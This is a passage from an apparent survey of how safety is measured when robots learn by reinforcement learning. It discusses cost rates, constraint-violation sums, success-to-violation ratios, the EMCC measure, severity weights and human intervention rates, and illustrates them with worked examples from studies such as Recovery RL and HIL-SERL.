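By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost above the budget was 97% lower than PPO's, but its cost rate was only about 75% lower. Part of this gap arises because the cost rate also includes cost within the budget. Violations early in training may account for some of the rest. TRPO-Lagrangian finished with less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian but had a higher cost rate, though these differences are small enough that they could be noise.

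Not all later simulated benchmarks have kept the cost rate. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Its main results tables cover only the final policies and list their cost divided by a limit of 25, so a score of 1.10 means 10% over the limit. The paper reports, for example, that on tasks with a speed limit, the final PPO-Lagrangian policies had 98% less cost than the PPO policies and 45% less reward.

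Ji and colleagues do give some information about training in a separate chart, which shows how often episode costs fell into ranges from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training at both extremes than CPO did, a difference that an average would hide. *CRAX* also evaluates policies mainly by their average episode cost, whereas *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* reports the cost rate.

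### Cost above a budget

Theoretical work on RL often measures the price of learning as *regret*. In each episode, the current policy's expected return falls short of the best policy's by some amount, and regret is the sum of these shortfalls. The equivalent for safety is *cumulative constraint violation*, which adds up how far the cost of each episode exceeds the budget $d$. It has a signed version and a positive-part version:

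$$V_{\text{signed}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-d),\qquad V_{+}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\;C_i-d).$$

Theorists usually apply these formulas to the expected cost of each policy, while an experimenter has only the observed costs $C_i$.

Suppose the budget is 25 per episode and a run has two episodes, with costs of 5 and 45. The excesses are −20 and 20. Their signed sum is 0, the same as for a run that stayed exactly on budget, because the episode under budget offsets the one over it. The positive parts are 0 and 20, so their sum is 20.

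Such cancellation is reasonable if the cost represents something like energy use, where lower use in one episode can make up for higher use in another. It makes little sense for collisions, since a careful episode does not repair a camera broken in the previous one. The cost rate has the same problem. If all episodes are equally long, two with costs of 5 and 45 have the same cost rate as two with costs of 25 each. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run with widely varying costs is clearly less desirable than a steady one with the same cost rate.

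The positive-part sum reflects the swings but excludes every violation within the budget. A run of 100 episodes with a cost of 25 in each scores 0 despite 2,500 violations. Ray and colleagues preferred to count all costs because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. Their argument is convincing when each unit of cost is a collision. The positive-part sum is then a useful addition to the total because it shows how far the run exceeded what its designers had accepted.

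Theorists prove limits on how fast these sums can grow. Suppose a theorem guarantees that $V_{+}$ is at most $10\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ episodes. After 100 episodes, the limit is 100, or an average excess of 1 per episode. After 10,000 episodes, it is 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. The average excess approaches zero as training continues, even though the limit on the total keeps growing. A real arm may train for only a few hundred episodes, so the constant (here 10) can matter more than the rate of growth.

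A cost budget limits only an average, so a robot can collide without exceeding it. A budget of 0.1 collisions per episode allows one collision in each of 10% of episodes, or ten in each of 1%. Ray and colleagues mention constraints that control more closely how costs are distributed across episodes, such as a limit on the probability that an episode's cost reaches a certain level or on the average cost of the worst episodes. These constraints can still permit some collisions.

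A budget of zero would permit no violations, but an algorithm has to estimate the cost of an action before it has much experience of the action's effects. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) presents an algorithm that tries to keep the cost of collecting data within the budget. It chooses shorter exploratory steps when it predicts that a full step would push the average cost above the budget, and it adjusts the maximum step according to the cost of recent data. The paper acknowledges that this does not control the cost effectively when the cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

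### Successes per violation

A robot that never moves has no violations, so it would rank first on every count and rate above. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the cumulative number of successes by the cumulative number of violations, adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero.

The method combines a task policy, trained to earn reward, with a recovery policy. A network called the *safety critic* estimates the risk of a future violation if the robot takes the proposed action. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of violations and continue learning during the training run.

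In six simulated domains, with ten seeds each, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported ratios 2 to 20 times those of the next best method. They also trained the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot, to move its instrument tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policy received only images from an overhead camera. Another neural network detected collisions from the robot's joint positions and other readings.

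On this physical robot, the ratio for Recovery RL was about three times as high as for the next best method. The hardware evidence is much more limited than the simulated evidence. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL with only two alternatives, one of which ignored constraints. The ratio also excludes the recorded pretraining data, which contained 6,000 steps on the robot, 649 of which violated constraints.

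A threefold improvement in the ratio can come from more successes or fewer violations. A method with 29 successes and 29 violations has a ratio of 1. Another method could reach a ratio of 3 with 89 successes and 29 violations, or with 29 successes and 9 violations. The second result means far less wear on the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plotted successes and violations separately, and Recovery RL generally did better on both measures on the physical robot. They do not list the hardware totals in the text, so other laboratories must read them from the plots.

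The safety critic's threshold on the physical robot was 0.05. This is a limit on discounted risk, not on the share of episodes that end in a collision. The critic discounts a future violation by a factor of 0.55 for each step until it occurs. A collision that is certain to happen five steps later has a risk score of $0.55^5\approx0.050$, just enough to trigger the recovery policy. At six steps, the score is 0.028, which is too low to trigger it. None of the violations on the physical obstacle task occurred while the recovery policy was active, and Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute them to the critic. In most of the simulated tasks, by contrast, the recovery policy had usually taken over before the violation but failed to prevent it.

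The ratio is 1 both for a robot that does nothing and for one with 50 successes and 50 violations. It is also very sensitive when violations are rare. With 100 successes, the ratio is 101 with no violations, 50.5 with one and 33.7 with two. Plots of the ratio during training therefore have a sawtooth shape, with a sudden drop at each violation.

In the Recovery RL experiments, an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds or violates a constraint. If no episode runs out of time, the ratio of successes to violations is little more than another way to express the success rate. For example, 300 successes and 100 violations give a ratio of about 3 and a success rate of 75%. The ratio alone no longer determines the success rate when some episodes end with neither a success nor a violation, as happens when a robot gets stuck.

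*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of this case. In it, a simulated Franka arm learned to push a peg through a maze without vision, using only its position and the forces it sensed. Heavy balls blocked part of the route, and the arm had to push them aside without exceeding a force limit. Exceeding the limit ended the episode.

Their method combines a recovery policy with variable stiffness, which determines how strongly the arm resists being pushed off course. They compared it with a version without a recovery policy and with two fixed-stiffness versions, one set to 300 newtons per metre and the other to 1,000. Each version trained three times for 1,500 episodes.

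The version with a stiffness of 300 had the fewest violations, but it was too soft to push the balls aside and got stuck. The cumulative count therefore ranks a robot that could not get past the obstacles as the safest. The ratio is the more sensible measure on this test. It ranks the variable-stiffness method first because that method had the most successes and the second fewest violations.

Dividing violations by exposure would probably have made the stuck robot look even better. Zhang and colleagues report that its training averaged 68.3 hours of computing time, compared with 14.5 hours for the variable-stiffness method. They explain that training is faster when episodes end early through success or violation. The stuck robot evidently had many long episodes, so its cost rate would be the smallest number of violations divided by what was probably the largest number of steps.

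The ratio varied widely between the three runs of the variable-stiffness method, although the numbers of successes and violations did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to dividing one number by the other. A reader who sees only the ratio could conclude that the method is much less consistent than it is. These training results come from simulation, and the researchers used the physical arm only to test finished policies.

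A ratio can also look good when the robot breaks its limits. Ji and colleagues divided average reward by average cost to compare different implementations of the same algorithms across ten simulated tasks. Their own implementation of CPO scored 0.56, the highest of the three CPO implementations, but it exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks. Low costs on the six tasks with speed limits brought down its average cost.

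### Episodes that end early

Stopping an episode at the first violation is sensible on hardware, since an arm that has hit an obstacle should not keep pushing. However, it limits the cost of each episode to 1. The largest episode cost is therefore the same for every method that has any violations, and the number of violations per episode equals the share of episodes that ended in a violation. An arm that always collides after 10 steps and one that always collides after 400 steps both have one violation per episode, but the first has 100 violations per 1,000 steps and the second has 2.5.

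An episode can also end early for a reason that incurs no cost. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes normally end when it falls over. Suppose each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. One policy falls after 100 steps, 50 of them above the limit. Another hops for the full 1,000 steps and exceeds the limit in 100 of them.

| Invented Hopper policy | Steps per episode | Cost per episode | Cost rate | Cost over 100,000 steps |
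|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Falls early | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| Keeps hopping | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The policy that falls has half the cost per episode because it has less time to break the limit. Under a budget of 50 per episode, it would count as safe and the other policy would not. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint by falling early, although it also loses the reward it could have earned by staying upright.

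The same ambiguity affects published results. In the tables by Ji and colleagues, PPO has a cost of about 550 per episode on Hopper and about 960 on a simulated humanoid. The tables do not include episode lengths, so Hopper's cost could be lower because it exceeded the speed limit less often or because it fell sooner.

The cost rate corrects for the difference in length but leaves out the fall. Counting each fall as one more violation would raise the first policy's cost per episode only from 50 to 51, so falls need a separate count.

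## How severe violations are and when they occur

A robot arm that presses a connector against a motherboard for 40 consecutive steps has the same cumulative violation count as one that brushes it 40 times for one step each. If the runs are equally long, the cost rates are also the same, but the first arm is more likely to bend a pin or overheat a motor. A total also counts a light touch the same as a hard blow, and it does not show whether the violations came in the first few minutes of training or the last.

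### Equal totals and unequal danger

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* describes a yes-or-no cost for the Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks. Under this cost, a robot running 1% over the speed limit is penalized the same as one running at twice the limit, although the faster robot has almost four times the kinetic energy.

Duration matters because some harm builds up over time. Lupu and colleagues tested the motors of their Open Ant robot by stalling its joints under a heavy load. On the cheaper version, a knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. Pauses between short bursts of effort would have given the motor time to cool.

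A laboratory that expects most failures in the first hour can put down mats and keep a technician nearby. Late failures are harder to plan for, and they cast doubt on the final policy. Some early risk comes from the algorithm's settings. SAC usually begins with random actions. Lupu and colleagues cut this phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot.

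### Expected maximum consecutive cost steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates long violations from brief ones. They call it expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It uses *rollouts*, which are the batches of episodes that an algorithm collects between updates of its policy. The calculation has four steps:

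1. Divide the training run into thirds.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken stretch of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each rollout, keep only the highest of these fractions.
4. Average the results over all rollouts in the same third of training.

If $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest costly stretch in episode $\tau$, $l_\tau$ is the episode's length and $D$ is a rollout, then

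$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MCC}_D\big].$$

Here is an invented example in which one third of training contains four rollouts, each with two episodes of 50 steps:

| Rollout | Longest violation, episode 1 | Longest violation, episode 2 | Highest fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 steps | 4 steps | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5 steps | 25 steps | 0.50 |
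| 3 | 0 steps | 5 steps | 0.10 |
| 4 | 10 steps | 8 steps | 0.20 |

The EMCC is the average of the last column, 0.25. This average hides how severe rollout 2 was, where the robot spent half an episode in a single violation. A second version of EMCC therefore uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, where the designer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.25$, only the worst quarter of the rollouts counts. Here that is rollout 2, so the second version of EMCC is 0.50.

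Eckel and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where simulated runs of 10 million steps provide many rollouts, but a hardware run is much shorter. If it has 30 rollouts, each third contains ten, and the worst tenth is a single rollout. The tail version is then a maximum, so one unlucky episode can determine it.

### A lower cost rate with longer violations

PointCircle is a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated robot must move in a circle without crossing marked boundaries. Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on it with three seeds each. The table shows four of them, with the tail version of EMCC. SAC-Lagrangian is the SAC counterpart of TRPO-Lagrangian, and WCSAC limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its average.

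| Algorithm (simulation) | Episodes per rollout | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| WCSAC | 1 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 20 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

TRPO-Lagrangian looks safer than SAC-Lagrangian by cost rate but more dangerous by EMCC. SAC-Lagrangian broke the limit on about twice as many steps, though its violations were probably shorter and more scattered. In the worst tenth of TRPO-Lagrangian's early rollouts, the longest violation lasted 83% of an episode on average.

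Part of this reversal may come from the way EMCC is defined. Each TRPO-Lagrangian value is the worst of 20 episodes, while each SAC-Lagrangian value comes from one. Suppose two algorithms behave identically. One episode in 20, at random, contains a violation lasting 80% of the episode, and in the rest the longest violation lasts 10%. With one episode per rollout, half of the worst tenth of rollouts are bad episodes and half are ordinary, so the tail version of EMCC is 0.45. With 20 episodes per rollout, about 64% of rollouts contain at least one bad episode, so every rollout in the worst tenth scores 0.80, and so does the tail version of EMCC.

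WCSAC is a fairer comparison with SAC-Lagrangian because both have one episode per rollout. WCSAC's cost rate is 0.18, about half that of SAC-Lagrangian, but its EMCC is higher in every third of training. A method can therefore have a lower cost rate but longer violations, even when the rollouts are the same size. The paper gives only means over three seeds, so the early difference in EMCC (0.84 versus 0.71) may be partly chance, but the later differences are much larger.

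A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. Eckel and colleagues also built a simple simulated task, Circle2D, in which the shortest route to the most rewarding point crosses a forbidden region. At the hardest level, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through. Its final policy has an average cost of 9 in episodes of up to 50 steps, above the limit of 5, yet its EMCC of 0.19 in the last third of training is the lowest of all five algorithms. The EMCC is low because nine steps in violation are only 18% of a 50-step episode, even if they occur in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost per episode, which would show that this policy exceeds the limit.

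The values for each third of training also show that safety does not always improve. EMCC generally fell for the two algorithms that learn only from recent data, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. It had no clear trend for the three SAC-based methods, which reuse older data. On the Hopper speed task, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC rose from 0.61 in the first third to 0.97 in the last.

### When a fall ends the episode

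Eckel and colleagues argue that dividing by episode length makes EMCC suitable for episodes that end early. In their Hopper example, early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a version of SAC, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian is less safe by EMCC, scoring 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB. This comparison again involves rollouts of different sizes, ten episodes against one. The argument is still reasonable for speeding, because a robot can exceed a speed limit for many steps in a row.

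This measure fails for a legged robot when the unsafe event is a fall and the episode ends at the first step of the fall. The longest run of unsafe steps is then always one step, so an episode with a fall scores $1/l_\tau$, where $l_\tau$ is the episode length in steps. A fall at step 20 scores 0.05, and a fall at step 400 scores 0.0025.

Suppose each rollout has ten episodes. Robot A falls in all ten, always at step 400. Robot B falls once, at step 20, and stays upright in the other nine. Robot A's EMCC is 0.0025 and Robot B's is 0.05, so Robot A looks 20 times safer although it falls ten times as often. The score also depends on the control rate, so doubling the number of steps per second halves the score for the same fall.

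One solution is to let the episode continue after a violation. In the simulated arm task of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the arm is penalized for every step it spends inside a pillar and can still reach its goal. The designers chose this rule because, when collisions ended the episode, the policy without their added safety term collided in 100% of training episodes. EMCC would work here only because the arm can pass through the simulated pillars.

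On a real legged robot, EMCC is more useful for conditions that can persist, such as excessive tilt or motor temperature. The separate count of falls should come with the time of each fall.

### Measuring force, energy and repairs

Even when EMCC works as intended, it measures how long a violation lasts, not how strong it is. Peak force is the most direct measure of a blow's strength. *ContactRL* (2025), which trains a robot arm to make contact with people, reports the median peak force and the share of attempts in which force exceeds 50 N. In simulation, an arm rewarded only for reaching its target exceeded 50 N in 52% of attempts. Adding rewards for gentle contact and smooth motion reduced the share to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 N. The median describes a typical contact, so it does not show how hard the worst ones were.

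Measuring peak force on hardware requires a fast sensor near the point of contact. At 200 readings a second, a 2-millisecond impact can fall between two readings. Meng and colleagues note that force readings are readily available in simulation but not on their deployed humanoid. In their simulator, neighbouring parts of the robot sometimes overlapped slightly, which produced enormous false forces, so they excluded contacts between adjacent parts. A single false reading like this can become the recorded peak for an entire run.

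Impact energy depends on mass and speed. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated $\tfrac12 mv^2$ for each part of a simulated humanoid as it fell. A 30 kg robot has 15 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 60 joules at 2 metres per second. On a real robot, the calculation requires each part's mass and its speed just before impact. The result describes potential harm, because hitting a mattress and hitting a concrete floor with the same energy can have very different consequences.

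Shi and colleagues also measured contact force and the speed of the joints when they reached the ends of their range. Of the four controllers tested, their protective policy had the lowest contact force and energy, but a controller that held its starting pose had the lowest joint speed at those limits. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore change which controller appears safest.

Repair time and replaced parts reflect actual harm more closely, and recording them takes only a clock and a logbook. Both also vary between laboratories. Lupu and colleagues repaired a broken leg on their 3D-printed robot within 10 minutes, but the same break could put a commercial robot out of use for weeks if the manufacturer has to fix it.

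| Measure | What researchers need | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | A fast sensor near the contact | Blows elsewhere on the robot, gradual wear |
| Impact energy | Mass and speed just before impact | How much the surface absorbs |
| Repair time | Start and end times, with waiting for parts listed separately | Damage that nobody has noticed |
| Parts replaced | A parts log and inspections before and after training | Wear that has not yet caused a failure |

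### Wear on the Open Ant

Some damage builds up gradually and cannot be tied to a single moment. While developing the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues found that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet as it learned to walk, and they fitted the feet with flexible plastic "socks". Ordinary footfalls caused this wear, so a count of falls, collisions or limit breaches would have missed it.

The robot's feet also ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, which altered the friction. If a laboratory trains one method after another on the same robot and floor, the later method may start with worn feet and a more slippery surface. During development, accumulated stress also cracked the leg housings, and the plastic gears in the cheaper motors wore down. Vibration during learning appeared to loosen a power connector, which interrupted communication with the motors.

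The learning curves in the published hardware results mark interruptions and manual stops but not wear. The broken leg appears as an interruption in the SARSA(λ) trials, but the caption of a photograph of the break places it in an experiment with SAC. A dated repair log would show which algorithm was controlling the robot when the leg broke.

Tasks that look gentle can also wear out hardware. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by moving a joystick. In early tests, plastic gears in its motors wore out, and so did the joystick, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The team traced the joystick's wear to jerky motor movements. They fitted metal gears, smoothed the motion and added software that briefly released a motor when its current exceeded 1,200 milliamps. They then ran about 145 hours of learning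 without intervention.

Researchers can estimate wear during training from data the motors already provide. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded *joint travel*, the total angle turned by all of a robot arm's joints. The arm used fixed policies rather than RL training, but the same record would work during a training run. The arm averaged 7,690 degrees of joint travel per success under one rule for choosing the next task and 8,326 under another.

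Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet checked joint travel against motor current or temperature. Joint travel is also the same for a smooth movement and a jerky one that cover the same angle, even though jerkiness wore out the joystick in *Physical Atari*. Foot thickness, measured before and after a run, would be better evidence of wear on a walking robot.

### Severity weights and their critics

A *severity weight* is a number that expresses how bad one kind of event is relative to another. If $n_k$ is the number of events of type $k$ and $w_k$ is their weight, the weighted total is

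$$W=\sum_k w_k n_k .$$

The weights could be criticized as arbitrary. Meng and colleagues chose a 2,000-to-1 ratio for the head and torso, while *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which also trains robots to fall softly, gave a battery pack a weight of 5 and every other part a weight of 1. Some of this difference is reasonable because the robots have different fragile parts. However, Shi and colleagues point out that a break in any part can stop a commercial robot from working, which is an argument for more equal weights.

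A large weight also does not guarantee that serious events will dominate the total. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gave collisions a severity cost of 25, but its main simulation produced no collisions, so the cost had no effect. In a second simulation, 108 of 600 episodes (18%) ended in a collision, but collisions made up only 0.06% of time steps, compared with 3.93% for near misses. If each near-miss step had a weight of 1 and each collision step a weight of 25, near misses would still contribute more than twice as much to the total as collisions.

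One way to answer the objection is to publish the count for each category beside the weighted total, so readers can apply their own weights. Telrandhe and Sharma do this with robot time, joint travel and human time, and they describe their weights as expressing what the operator values.

Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which of two rules ranks better. In one hardware test, a rule that asked for help after two consecutive failures used 15% more robot time per success than a simpler rule, 8% more joint travel and over four times as much human time. It would therefore rank worse under any positive weights on these three quantities. The test had only five sessions, so the ranking is still uncertain.

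The weights can determine which method ranks as safer when one has fewer hard collisions and the other has fewer light ones. Suppose method A causes 2 hard collisions and 30 light ones, while method B causes 5 hard and 10 light. If a light collision has a weight of 1 and a hard one has a weight of $w$, the totals are $2w+30$ for A and $5w+10$ for B. Method A ranks as safer only if a hard collision is considered more than about 6.7 times as bad as a light one.

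## Human interventions, emergency stops and automatic takeovers

On a real robot, a person or a safety program often steps in before a fall or collision happens, so the record shows only an *intervention*, which is any takeover from the learning policy. Many papers plot how much intervention a robot needed as it learned. Because some interventions have nothing to do with danger, a decline in this curve does not necessarily mean that the robot is becoming safer.

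### Five kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What happens | What it usually indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective teleoperation | A person steers the robot for a while, then hands control back | Teaching, sometimes danger |
| Manual reset | A person puts the robot or the objects back at the start | Routine labour, sometimes task failure |
| Emergency stop | A person or a monitor halts all motion | Danger, sometimes a false alarm |
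| Action filtering | Software changes or refuses a command before the robot carries it out | A command that would break a limit |
| Recovery-policy takeover | A separate controller steers the robot back to a safe state | A high estimate of risk |

Corrective teleoperation is the hardest to interpret. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots in dexterous manipulation with human help, describes interventions as replacing "unsafe or unproductive policy actions". Stopping the arm from hitting a camera and nudging a slow arm towards a slot therefore each count as one intervention. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the situations in which a robot needs human help, and one of its categories covers both obstacles that could cause a collision, which may break something, and obstacles that could leave the robot stuck, which may only lose time.

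A manual reset often follows a success, because someone has to pull the connector out of the slot before the next attempt. Resets can also reflect the size of the training area, as they did for Ha and colleagues' walking robot. An emergency stop is a stronger sign of danger, but an operator may also press the button because a cable has come loose or a visitor has walked in.

An action filter, such as the speed check on Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues' assembly arm, can block hundreds of commands without anyone noticing. Each blocked command is a bad one that the policy proposed but the robot did not carry out.

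A low number of recovery-policy takeovers may mean that the danger detector missed something, as it did in the physical obstacle task of Thananjeyan and colleagues. A more sensitive detector would have produced more takeovers there, and probably fewer violations.

### Two operators supervising the same policy

Suppose a robot arm running a fixed policy makes 100 attempts to insert a connector. In 30 of them, the connector approaches the slot at a bad angle. If nobody intervened, the contact force would exceed its limit in 6 of those 30 attempts, and the connector would slide free in the other 24.

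A cautious operator takes over whenever the angle looks wrong. A tolerant operator waits until the force reaches 80% of the limit, which happens in 10 attempts, including the 6 dangerous ones. In 2 of those 6, the force passes the limit before the tolerant operator can react.

| Supervision (invented example) | Interventions | Force violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious operator | 30 | 0 |
| Tolerant operator | 10 | 2 |
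| Nobody | 0 | 6 |

The policy is the same in all three rows, yet judging by interventions makes it look three times as safe under the tolerant operator as under the cautious one, while it looks safest under the cautious operator if violations are counted instead. Adding the two counts does not help, because the totals are 30, 12 and 6, and the unsupervised robot would appear safest.

An intervention hides what the policy would have done next. The two counts together still put limits on it. Let $V$ be the number of attempts in which a violation happened under the policy's control, and let $I_0$ be the number in which someone took over before any violation. If $U$ is the number of attempts that would have contained a violation without supervision, then

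$$V\le U\le V+I_0 .$$

$U$ equals the lower limit if every interrupted attempt would have ended harmlessly, and the upper limit if none would have. For the cautious operator, $U$ is between 0 and 30. For the tolerant operator, $V$ is 2 and $I_0$ is 8, so $U$ is between 2 and 10. The true value, 6, lies within both ranges, but the cautious operator's range is much wider because that operator interrupted more attempts. Interrupting an attempt can protect the robot, but it also makes the policy harder to measure.

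Replacing a fast automatic monitor with a slow one can reduce the number of stops even if the robot hits things just as hard, and so can a tolerant operator. For example, a force monitor that averages its readings over half a second may not react to a blow lasting a tenth of a second.

During training, the cautious operator would give the algorithm 30 corrections to learn from and the tolerant one would give it 10, so their policies would soon diverge. To measure the difference between the operators, researchers could show both of them the same recorded attempts and ask when they would have taken over.

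Human control also changes the exposure. Suppose a person controls 40% of the steps early in training and none at the end, and the policy breaks a limit on 1% of the steps it controls throughout. Counted over all steps, violations rise from 6 to 10 per 1,000 although the policy is no more dangerous. The fairer rate is

$$\frac{C_\pi}{T-T_{\text{human}}},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the number of violations under the policy's control, $T$ is the total number of steps and $T_{\text{human}}$ is the number of human-controlled steps. Violations that occur while a person is steering need a separate count.

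### The intervention rate in HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) is a system for training robot arms with human corrections. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it on physical arms for tasks such as inserting memory modules, assembling furniture and threading a timing belt over pulleys.

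Training usually starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The policy then controls the arm while an operator watches. The operator can take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions, and hand back control later, several times in one episode if needed. The algorithm stores the operator's actions with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so each correction becomes training data.

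Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the fraction of steps in an episode that are under human control. They plot a running average over 20 episodes. On the tasks they plot, the rate eventually reaches 0%. The final policies succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials on each individual task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks and 6 hours on the timing belt.

Together, these results are good evidence that the policies no longer needed help with the task. The decline in the intervention rate is harder to interpret because it was partly planned. The operators intervened often at first to demonstrate solutions from different positions, then deliberately intervened less as the policy improved. They also avoided repeatedly giving long corrections that led to success, because these can make the algorithm overestimate how good its actions are.

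The plan also affected the comparison with HG-DAgger, a method that trains a policy to imitate human corrections. HG-DAgger's intervention rate did not fall consistently, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign that its policy was not steadily improving. However, they had aimed to give HG-DAgger a comparable number of interventions per episode so that both methods received similar human data. The experimental design therefore partly determined the number of interventions.

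Luo and colleagues also trained a version of their system with 200 demonstrations but no corrective interventions. It succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting a memory module and in none at assembling a car dashboard, while the version trained with interventions succeeded in every trial of both tasks. The robot learned a lot from the interventions, so a laboratory that avoided them to make its training look safer could end up with a policy that does not work.

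In the Jenga task, the robot learned to whip a block out of a wooden tower without toppling it. Human corrections would have been impractical, so Luo and colleagues used none. The intervention rate would therefore have been zero from the first episode, regardless of how many towers fell.

The main text does not report how many collisions or emergency stops occurred, so readers cannot compare the intervention curves with a count of violations. For tasks involving contact, a low-level controller limits how far the commanded position can move ahead of the arm's actual position, which restricts the force the arm applies. Luo and colleagues also note that the computer booted after the robot had assembled its motherboard, which they present as evidence that training did not damage the delicate components. This is useful evidence against serious damage, but it does not show how often the arm pressed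 too hard.

The rate also combines the number of interventions with their length. Ten interventions of 5 steps each give the same rate as one of 50 steps. Luo and colleagues report long, sparse interventions early in training and shorter ones later, so the rate could fall even while the operator intervened more often.

The intervention rate averaged over episodes can differ from the rate over all steps. If a person controls 50 of 100 steps in one episode and none of 20 in the next, the mean of the two episode rates is 25%, but the person controlled 42% of all steps. Episodes often become shorter as a policy improves, so papers need to state which average they use.

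### Newer studies of human-assisted learning

*ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the same kind of rate, the mean share of human-controlled steps per episode, on five real manipulation tasks. It plots this rate during training for HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, SiLRI and its own method, alongside autonomous success, which counts only episodes completed without human intervention. Leaving out assisted successes avoids a problem that Luo and colleagues noticed in their own HG-DAgger curves, where successes with human help probably made the policy look better than it was.

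Autonomous success during training still depends on the operator. In the invented example, the cautious operator interrupts 30 attempts, so the policy can complete at most 70 on its own, while the tolerant operator interrupts only 10, so the same policy can complete up to 90. *ReF-HIL* also tests the final policies without human intervention, which removes this effect from the final results but does not measure danger earlier in training.

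A study can also reduce human intervention by automating some of it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an automatic intervention agent alongside the task policy on a real UR7e arm, and a person can still override the robot. Its human intervention rate counts only the steps a person controls, so it excludes steps where the automatic agent takes over from the task policy. A lower rate may reflect a real saving in labour, but it does not by itself show that the task policy has become safer. The operator uses one SpaceMouse for both corrections and safety overrides, so a record of its movements would not distinguish between them.

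*Res-HIL* makes the timing of interventions part of the reward. If the algorithm rewards a policy for avoiding interventions, a lower intervention rate may mean that the policy has learned what this particular operator tolerates. A second operator could supervise the trained policy to check this.

A low intervention rate does not necessarily mean that people spent less time on supervision. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes HIL-SERL as needing continuous human intervention throughout training, even though HIL-SERL's published intervention rate falls to zero. The two descriptions are compatible if "intervention" includes watching the robot. An operator who spends an hour watching the robot without taking control has an intervention rate of 0%.

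### Failsafe stops in provably safe learning

The number of interventions has a different meaning when a safeguard can guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) combined RL with a *safety shield*, a program that checks whether the robot can still stop safely. They looked for ways to make the shield intervene less often.

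Each action chosen by the policy lasts for several time steps, and the shield runs at every step. It plans one more step of the intended motion followed by a complete stop, and calculates all the space the robot could occupy during this plan. It also calculates all the space that people and obstacles could reach in the same time. The plan passes if the two never overlap:

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{robot}}([t_{k-1},t_k])\cap\mathcal{O}_{\text{obs}}([t_{k-1},t_k])=\varnothing\quad\text{for every interval } k .$$

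If the plan passes, the robot takes the step. If not, it makes a *failsafe intervention*, carrying out the stop from the last plan that passed. If the robot starts in a safe state, it always has a verified way to stop.

Thumm and colleagues tested two ways to avoid these stops. Both check in advance whether the robot can safely complete the whole action and then stop. *Proactive replacement* swaps an action that fails the check for a random one that passes. *Proactive projection* looks for a safe target close to the policy's original target. If neither finds an acceptable action, the robot uses a neutral action such as not moving, and the shield keeps running. They also tried a constrained RL method that treated each failsafe intervention as a cost.

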